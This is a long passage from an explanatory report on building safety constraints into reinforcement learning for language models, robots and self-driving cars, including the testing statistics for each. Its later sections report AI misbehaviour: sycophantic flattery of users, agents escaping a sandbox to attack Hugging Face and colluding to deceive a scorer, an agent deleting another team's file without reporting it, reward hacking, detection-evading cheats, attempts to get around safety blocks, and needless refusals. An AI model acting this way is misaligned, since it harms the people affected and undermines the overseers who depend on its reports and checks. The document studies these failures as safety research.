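π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp( (r(y) − λ × c(y)) / β )

Reweighting sample answers from the frozen model in this way gives an estimate of the average cost at any λ. Since that cost never rises as λ increases, repeatedly halving the search range finds the λ that meets the limit. Suppose the frozen model gives answers A and B equally often, and β is 1. At λ = 0.5, the best policy still gives them equally often, and the average cost is 0.5. At λ = 1, A's share drops to 18% and the average cost to −0.45. The search ends at λ ≈ 0.73, where A's share is one third and the average cost is 0. A single fixed multiplier produces this mixture, whereas the delivery robot's multiplier had to swing back and forth.

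Tests used Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-3B with 1,024 prompts. On the Llama model, the resulting λ was 0.6. As scored by separate reward and cost models, this value balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than ignoring cost or setting λ to 2. It also made the model more helpful than one retrained with SafeDPO, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF had the best balance of all.

When a second judge, the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini, rated the answers, however, changing λ made hardly any difference. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness were closely correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models), as if it were rating overall quality. That is plausible, but the cost model may also measure differences that matter little to other raters.

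Constrained decoding applies the same score earlier, to each token as the model generates it. The derivation doesn't carry over exactly, because whether a sentence is harmful can depend on how it ends. The three token-by-token methods in the test produced fairly harmless responses, but these received lower helpfulness ratings from the scoring models than the untreated model's responses.

Choosing among complete answers takes extra computation for every prompt. It is weaker than a safety filter because it still returns an answer when every candidate is harmful. The calibration also depends on users sending prompts like those in the calibration set.

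### How much is a guarantee worth if the cost model is wrong?

Each of these limits applies to a learned score. Suppose the cost model gives −5 to confident but wrong advice about drug doses. HC-RLHF would count that advice as evidence of safety, RePO would register no violation, and the run-time method would rank it above a cautious answer with the same reward and a cost of −1. Adding test prompts would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't correct the score.

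The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.8% of test answers as safe or harmful and correctly ordered 70.4% of pairs. Annotators agreed with one another on only about two-thirds of safety labels, so some of the model's errors reflect disagreement about what is harmful.

Pandit and colleagues trace other errors to the training formula. Five answers to a prompt give ten pairs to rank but only five safety labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels. A harmless answer may end up with a positive cost if it is repeatedly ranked below even more harmless ones. They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words. For example, it marked an answer as unsafe even though the answer called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and told the user not to attempt it.

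Their own cost model learns only from safe and unsafe labels, on 2,500 examples. The two cost models and human experts judged the Safe RLHF model's answers to 1,000 prompts:

| Cost model | Answers marked safe | Experts agreed | Experts disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | 786 | 714 | 72 |

The new cost model recognised far more of the safe answers, which should make a model trained on it less overcautious. But when it marked an answer as safe, it was wrong 9.2% of the time, about the same as the old one's 8.5%. Even if every answer met the limit by this measure, about one in 11 could still be harmful. In another test of 120 prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, the new system gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. The new system's own cost model judged the answers, so this result deserves less weight than the human comparisons.

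Training can also make a cost model less accurate. RL favours answers that score well, including harmful ones the cost model misses, so the cost model may make more errors on the trained model's answers than on a fixed test set. Peng and colleagues had to scale the reward and cost terms carefully to keep the language model from writing meaningless text that scored well on both the reward and cost models.

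One response is to train a model to do well under the worst of a range of possible objectives, as Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*. Their language-model experiment used a model with only 70 million parameters and tested whether training converged. It varied the weight on cost but not the cost model itself, so it doesn't show whether the approach protects against a faulty cost model.

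The approach in the original Safe RLHF experiment is better tested. Dai and colleagues collected new human labels on the latest model's answers in every round, so the cost model could learn from its recent mistakes. They also had people judge the final answers. This is expensive, but a count of harmful answers by people who had no part in the training score is better evidence of harmlessness than a proof about the score.

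Constrained RLHF still appears to be at the proposed stage, since none of these methods has a published record with real users. The experiments mostly used open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and tested them on prepared prompts. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also take images, and its results also come from benchmarks. Dai and colleagues released their data and code, so somebody may have built a product with them, but their paper reports no deployment.

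## How do makers of released language models build safety into reinforcement learning?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published several methods that reward a language model for following written safety rules. Unlike Safe RLHF, these methods set no limit on how often the model may break the rules. Separate software provides firmer limits by checking what the model does while people use it.

### Turning written rules into a reward

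Safe RLHF relies on people to label answers as safe or harmful, and those labels go out of date when a company changes its rules. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which replaces all the human labels for harm with a short list of written principles.

First, the model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the RL stage, the model writes two answers to each prompt, and a language model picks the one that fits a principle better. Anthropic trains a reward model on these choices and on human judgements of which answers are more helpful. The reward model gives a single score for helpfulness and harmlessness together, so there is no separate cost to limit.

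OpenAI's rule-based rewards break the rules into smaller pieces. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, explain that without precise instructions, human annotators can produce data that make a model overcautious or judgmental. Their method uses a language model to check each answer against simple statements, such as "the answer refuses" or "the answer judges the user". The reward is

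helpfulness score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where pᵢ is the checker's estimate of the probability that statement i is true, and wᵢ is the weight on that statement. Suppose a request calls for a refusal, which has a weight of 2, while judging the user has a weight of −1.5. A refusal that lectures the user might have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.80, which add 0.76 to its reward. A polite refusal with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.05 gains 1.89. If the company changes its policy, it can edit the statements instead of paying people to label everything again.

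Mu and colleagues report a score of 97.1 for this method, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback. The score is the harmonic mean of how often the model avoids unsafe answers and how often it avoids needless refusals. A model that gave no unsafe answers but refused 15% of harmless requests would score about 92.

### Teaching the model the policy itself

Both methods teach the rules indirectly, through examples and scores. Deliberative alignment instead trains the model to reason about the text of the policy before it answers. OpenAI introduced this method in December 2024 and used it for its o1 and o3 models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps.

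OpenAI assigns every safety-related prompt to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of which answers are safe. OpenAI adds the specification to the prompt and has a reasoning model work through it before answering. A second model, which also has the specification, removes the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answers from the original prompt alone, so the model has to recall the relevant rules. After that, OpenAI uses RL to reward the model for correctly complying or refusing.

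### The trouble with rewarding refusals

A model rewarded for refusing the right requests learns to judge the request, and small changes in wording can mislead it. Yuan and colleagues give the example of two requests for the wiring and current needed to set off a pyrotechnic igniter remotely. o3 fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise but refused the one that asked for the same information more bluntly.

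A model can also err by refusing needlessly. The same question about viruses may come from a student or from somebody planning an attack, and a model that can only comply or refuse will either help the attacker or refuse the student. A company that tells its model never to answer virology questions blocks a great deal of legitimate work.

OpenAI's answer, which it first used in GPT-5 in August 2025, was to reward safe-completions. These give as much help as the policy allows. The reward for an answer is

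r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its compliance with the policy, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation gets s = 0, and a borderline one gets something in between. Helpfulness can be direct, when the answer does what the user asked, or indirect, when it explains a refusal and offers a useful alternative.

Suppose a user asks which methods car thieves find most effective. OpenAI's policy permits a broad overview of well-known methods but no practical instructions. The table uses invented scores and simplifies refusal training to a reward of 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one.

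| Answer | h | s | Safe-completion reward | Refusal training, if the request counts as harmful | Refusal training, if it counts as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for stealing a particular model of car | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overview of common methods, with advice for owners | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

Under refusal training, the overview never does better than the instructions, however the developer classifies the request. Safe-completions make the overview the best answer.

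Because the scores are multiplied, an answer with a safety score of zero gets a total of zero however helpful it is, just as a bad score in one category could cancel out the others in Xiaomi's driving simulator. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while "strictly adhering" to the policy, but their formula doesn't make safety a constraint, since a model can make up for a lower safety score with more helpfulness. An answer with a helpfulness score of 1.0 and a safety score of 0.8 gets 0.8, which is higher than the score for the fully compliant overview.

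The formula can also reward risky answers. Suppose a more detailed answer always gets full marks for helpfulness but is a severe violation 20% of the time. Its average reward is again 0.8, so training favours it over the overview. A severe violation also scores no lower than a safe but completely useless answer, because both get zero. The published formula doesn't prevent this, though OpenAI may use other penalties that do.

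### Did safe-completions reduce harm and needless refusals?

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and each model answered every prompt four times.

Outside reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They didn't see OpenAI's policy, so they applied their own idea of what was safe.

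| Model | Answers judged safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Smaller model, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completions) | 90% | 56% |

The unsafe answers also became less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, automatic graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. This reduces the damage when a model fails, since a vague hint is much less harmful than a working recipe.

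The evidence on needless refusals is weaker. The controlled experiment found only a small gain in helpfulness on clearly harmless prompts. The largest gain, more than one point on a four-point scale, came on malicious prompts. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and general safety advice scores 2, so much of the improvement may come from more useful refusals. The experiment also found that unsafe answers to malicious requests about illicit behaviour were slightly more common, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor.

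### What current models use

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published when the model came out in September, still uses the rate of safe completions as its main measure of how the model handles difficult requests. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgmental warnings. The company trains Astra on a large set of examples that apply its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Training also penalises cheating and unauthorised actions.

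These methods are used in deployed products. OpenAI describes them as rewards, penalties and examples, and gives no limit on the expected number of violations. Some of its rules vary with the user. Astra has learned to refuse more requests when OpenAI's systems have flagged a user as high-risk, and it applies stricter rules on subjects such as eating disorders when those systems identify a user as under 18.

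Anthropic adds a safety filter after training. In September 2026 it released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same parameters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from carrying out certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. As with a car's safety filter, the company can therefore tighten the limit for one group of users without retraining the model.

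### How an extra reward made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

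OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation for the sycophancy of its April update. OpenAI's training combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weights on them shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

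A small change in reward weights can make a model favor flattery over candor. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.3, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.8. If the primary reward has 70% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.54 to 0.45. If the primary reward's share falls to 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.55 to 0.50. Adding another goal therefore relaxes the rule against flattery even if nobody decides to relax it.

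OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, as people tend to like flattery. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released it anyway. It has since added one and committed to treating such faults as reasons to block a launch. This is a kind of limit, but it applies to the finished model rather than to training.

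Measurements have also shown where sycophancy persists. In results Anthropic published in May 2026, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Sycophancy could therefore be a serious problem for the people who most need a candid answer, even with an average of 9%.

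### When the harm is in the action

A language model working as an agent carries out tasks on a computer, so it can do harm without writing anything harmful. It may delete a colleague's files or spend a user's money. It may also find a way to score well on a task without doing it properly, which researchers call reward hacking.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

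The AI security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one of its 25 scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
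| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, so training agents doesn't inevitably make them cheat often. We can't tell from the scores which part of a company's training made the difference. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that did 1,000 such tasks a day would cheat on eight of them.

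Models may also cheat more when tasks are harder to do honestly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that grades the work. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

OpenAI's results for Astra are more encouraging. The company took some of the hardest problems from the test its agents had been working on in July and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, though it solved only 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to imitate this test, so the effect of penalizing cheating on other tasks seems to have carried over to this one. It also warns that two planted targets are limited evidence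 about other tasks.

OpenAI also tested the agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent must ask the user before acting.

| Unintended outcome | Sol | Sol with policy | Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
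| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The instructions cut Sol's failures by more than half but made little difference to Astra, whose training had already removed most of its failures. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke mistakes, so failure rates in ordinary use should be lower. But an agent that makes an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of tests, even when given the policy, hasn't learned a hard constraint.

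### Instructions, penalties and locks

Telling an agent not to cheat helps, but not reliably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity problems. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs without any warning, and in 8.5% when given a list of forbidden behaviours and threatened with automatic failure. Four models cheated more when warned, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own systems.

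Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading if other agents have seen it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which 34% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected.

A developer can penalise cheating during training, as OpenAI does, but only when it is detected. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that such a penalty can teach a model to cheat in ways that escape detection. Undetected cheating still earns its full reward, so training makes it more common.

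Their alternative, GRAFT, stores what the model learns from cheats the detector flags in a separate set of parameters, instead of deducting reward. The developer removes those parameters after training. In experiments with small models and simple detectors, this also prevented cheats that the detector had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. Nobody has shown that it works on a model the size of Astra.

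Removing the opportunity to cheat is often simpler. Thaman found that basic changes to the test environment cut cheating by 87.7%, or 5.7 percentage points, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The changes didn't make the models any worse at the tasks. OpenAI's Auto-review, a safety filter for its coding agents, has a second model check certain commands and block the unsafe ones. When OpenAI tested how agents respond to being blocked, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

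### Would a formal constraint do better than a good reward?

The sycophancy episode is a good argument for using a constraint. If OpenAI had measured flattery and set a limit on it, the new reward from user ratings would have increased flattery, and the Lagrange multiplier would have risen until flattery came back down. With fixed weights, every new reward can weaken an old safeguard, and the developer has to notice and correct it by hand.

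A company could also publish its limit, such as no more than one unauthorised purchase per 1,000 tasks. The formula h × s contains no such limit, but SafeVLA trained robots under a similar one for unsafe actions, and in principle a company could train a software agent the same way.

The argument against using a multiplier is that it can only respond to measured harm. OpenAI wasn't tracking sycophancy in its release tests, so it might well have left it out of a list of costs too. A flawed detector causes more trouble, because once an agent learned to cheat undetected, the measured cost would fall below its limit and the multiplier would decrease, even though the agent was cheating as much as before.

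Safe-completions also avoid a weakness in Safe RLHF, which limits average cost and so lets very safe answers to some prompts offset harmful answers to others. The formula prevents this by scoring each answer separately and capping the safety score at 1.

A stricter reward could be zero for any answer that broke the policy, even slightly. The model could then no longer make up for small violations by being more helpful, but if it often broke the policy early in training, it would get little guidance on how to improve. The walking robot that lost the reward for a whole episode at every violation learned nothing for the same reason.

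Experiments haven't shown whether a constraint works better than multiplying the scores for helpfulness and safety. Dai and colleagues found that an adaptive multiplier beat seven fixed weights, but they used a small model and subtracted the cost from the reward instead of multiplying the two scores. OpenAI compared safe-completions with refusal training, not with a constraint.

Whether a formal limit would help probably depends on the harm. Software can count purchases, deletions and messages sent without permission, so a limit on them would be meaningful, though blocking such actions until the user approves them would be better still. Flattery and dangerous advice are matters of judgement, so a limit on them would be only as good as the model that scores the answers. A company would probably gain more from improving that model than from adding a multiplier to enforce the limit.

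## How much testing shows that a constraint holds?

Suppose a company promises that its shopping agent will make at most one unauthorised purchase per 1,000 tasks, and a tester runs 1,000 tasks without finding one. The promise could still be false. An agent that averages one such purchase per 1,000 tasks would pass this test 37% of the time. It would pass a test of 3,000 tasks only 5% of the time.

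### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would pass all n trials less than 5% of the time.

A language model that gives no harmful reply to 1,000 test prompts may still give harmful replies to 0.3% of prompts. At a million prompts a day, that would be 3,000 harmful replies. The test also counts only the failures that the grader recognises. The cost models that Pandit and colleagues tested were wrong about roughly 9% of the answers they marked as safe.

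Fatal crashes are rare, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

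Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail that test, because it has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. After a death, the tester has to estimate the rate instead. Estimating it to within 20% with 95% confidence takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

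A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet that large would probably consist of customers' cars on public roads, so the public would bear the risk during the test.

Injuries are easier to measure because human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Just under 4 million miles without an injury would show that a car does no worse than human drivers. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are therefore good evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the true rate could still be 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles.

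### What counts as a trial

The rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure and that the result of one doesn't affect the next. If a tester makes 1,000 prompts by rewording 50 questions, the test is closer to 50 trials, and the failure rate could be about 6%. The trials also have to resemble real use, including people who keep rewording a harmful request until something works.

Cars in a fleet share the same software, so they tend to fail together. For example, seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes on one day in May 2026, and those failures were hardly independent. A million miles on dry roads also provide little evidence of how safely the cars drive on ice.

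A software update complicates the count because the updated car is technically a different car. Waymo's release of August 2025 led its cars to drive on past stopped school buses, so a record from before the release would have made the updated cars look safer than they were. Restarting the count after every update would be too strict, since a change to the seat heating doesn't affect braking. But retraining a policy can change its behaviour in any situation, as Guan and Li found when retraining caused failures in far more driving scenarios than it fixed.

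Kalra (2017) told a congressional committee, in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, that nobody had a proven, practical way to determine how safe autonomous vehicles were before widespread use. She suggested allowing a small number on the road at first and raising the cap once they had proved safe in service. By the rule of three, ten million miles without an injury in an early stage would put an upper bound of 30 per 100 million miles on the injury rate. That is well below the human rate, but ten million miles would be too few to show whether the death rate was also lower.

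### Training the traffic to cause trouble

Testers can find rare failures faster by making dangerous situations more common, but a test designed only to cause crashes won't show how often they would occur on a real road. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues use RL to find failures quickly and still estimate how often crashes would occur. They train the cars around the test car to make dangerous moves at well-chosen moments, then correct the results for how rare those moves are in ordinary traffic.

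The correction, called importance sampling, gives each crash the weight

W = P / q

where P is the probability of the surrounding cars' moves in ordinary traffic, and q is their probability in the test. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of tests.

Suppose a sharp cut-in happens once in 10,000 ordinary drives and causes a crash one time in 20. Ordinary testing would produce about one crash per 200,000 drives. If the trained traffic cuts in on one drive in ten, 1,000 drives produce 100 cut-ins and about five crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001 because cut-ins are 1,000 times as frequent as in ordinary driving. The estimate is therefore 5 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one crash in 200,000 drives, which matches the true rate.

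Training such traffic is difficult because almost nothing in ordinary driving is relevant to crashes. Feng and colleagues discard every time step at which a crash was not possible within a short time, such as a second, and join the remaining steps together. In one experiment, which rewarded the traffic only for causing crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. PPO learned to cause crashes from the remaining data but learned nothing from the full data.

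The reward for measuring a crash rate is different. It deducts the most for crashes that are common in real traffic but rare in the test, because those make the estimate least reliable. The training data come from a fixed policy. When the data came instead from the policy being trained, crashes in the test became more frequent, but the method underestimated the true rate.

The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

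| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

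For the 400-metre highway, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic, and the two crash rates agreed within the margin of error. On the tracks, a real Lincoln with open-source driving software reacted to simulated cars. Nobody could run 25 million track tests for comparison, so the largest speed-ups are the least directly confirmed.

The trained traffic also gave an accurate crash rate for a second driving model without retraining, again about 1,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. A developer could therefore repeat the test on each new version of its software.

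The traffic model covers only moving vehicles and the shape of the road. It leaves out weather and temporary changes such as roadworks, so testing with it would not have found the fault that sent Waymo's cars into construction zones. The weights also depend on the model of ordinary driving. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the resulting crashes will be about twice as common as estimated.

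Michigan Engineering (2023) reports that Feng expects the approach to work for medical robots and aerospace systems too. It would be harder to use on a language model. A developer can train an attacker to write prompts that draw harmful replies, but can't calculate a failure rate from its successes without knowing how often real users send such prompts. That frequency can jump as soon as an effective prompt spreads online.

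### Benchmarks with a budget for harm

Research benchmarks avoid the problem of rare violations by making them common. In Safety Gym, OpenAI's test suite from 2019, a simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while keeping out of danger zones and avoiding fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. The layout changes every episode. Each step with an unsafe contact normally adds 1 to the episode's cost. Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and limited the average cost to 25, so a robot could spend an average of 2.5% of its time in violation and still pass.

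Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept the budget of 25 in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a larger successor with more robots, camera input and tasks for several agents. In their published results for eight constrained algorithms on 20 navigation tasks, the average cost exceeded the budget in 87 of the 160 combinations of algorithm and task. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on the fewest tasks, six, but received only 36% of plain PPO's reward on average. On six other tasks, where the robot only had to stay below a speed limit, the algorithms exceeded the budget in 4 of 48 combinations.

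An algorithm can also stay within budget by achieving very little. When a simulated car had to press buttons, PPO-Lagrangian used less than half its budget and earned 1% of plain PPO's reward.

These scores are from 2023, but Tetteh and Fleming's 2026 navigation tests, described earlier, give no sign that the problem has gone away.

Scores also depend on how an algorithm is implemented, so small differences in rank mean little. On a task where a simple robot moves to a series of goals, PPO-Lagrangian broke the constraint in Ji and colleagues' implementation, with an average cost 1.5 times the budget, but met it in OpenAI's, with 0.77 times the budget.

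### What an average under budget can hide

If two robots each run 40 episodes of 1,000 steps, one might brush against something in 25 separate steps of every episode, while the other has 39 clean episodes and spends the whole of the 40th in a danger zone. Both have an average cost of 25 per episode, so both pass, although the first breaks the rules in every episode.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes a measure that separates these cases: the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, averaged over episodes. The robot with brief contacts scores 1 and the other scores 25. But because the measure is an average, a robot that spent 25 steps in a row in a danger zone in every episode would also score 25.

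For tasks where any violation could be disastrous, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measure the share of unsafe steps and aim for zero. Their *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* uses six simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to driving among other cars. They argue that if the limit on an episode's total violations is set close to zero, the policy either stops improving or keeps exceeding the limit, because it is hard to tell which action was at fault in an episode of thousands of steps.

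They instead limit the expected discounted future cost to 0.1 at every state the system visits. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision certain to happen in 100 steps counts as 0.37, so it exceeds the limit well before it happens. But an immediate 10% chance of a single unsafe step counts as 0.1, which is allowed. Violations can therefore occur even when every state meets the limit, so tests still need to count them.

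When tests find no violations, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate at about 3 divided by the number of episodes. After 100 test episodes without a violation, up to about 3% of future episodes could still contain one.

### Does a high rank carry over to hardware?

Neither benchmark tests whether its ranking of algorithms would hold on physical robots. Ray and colleagues describe their tasks as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them, and Ji and colleagues leave the transfer to physical robots for future work. A direct test would run policies from several algorithms on the same real robot and compare their ranking there with their ranking in simulation.

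Results on real robots would probably differ from those in Safety Gym's simulations. Safety Gym's danger zones are circles on the floor that a robot can drive straight through, while a real obstacle would stop the robot or fall over. The simulated distance sensors use objects' true positions, and each detects only one kind of object, so the robot never mistakes a vase for a goal.

The walking robots and the air hockey arm described earlier mostly kept to their limits on real hardware, even though the arm's aim got much worse. But each experiment took only one method from simulation to hardware, so they don't show whether the method that does best in simulation would also do best on hardware.

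Disturbing the simulation is a cheaper but partial test. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym* to do this repeatably, by adding errors to a robot's commands and sensor readings and changing its inertia. Errors in sensor readings can matter a great deal. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained policies to withstand errors that build up over time, and report that this cut the safety cost under attack by a factor of up to 190. Their attacker chooses errors that do harm, so ordinary sensor noise should be milder. Still, if an algorithm drops in the rankings when the simulated robot becomes 10% heavier, it will probably drop on a real robot too, and a developer can find that out without damaging a robot.
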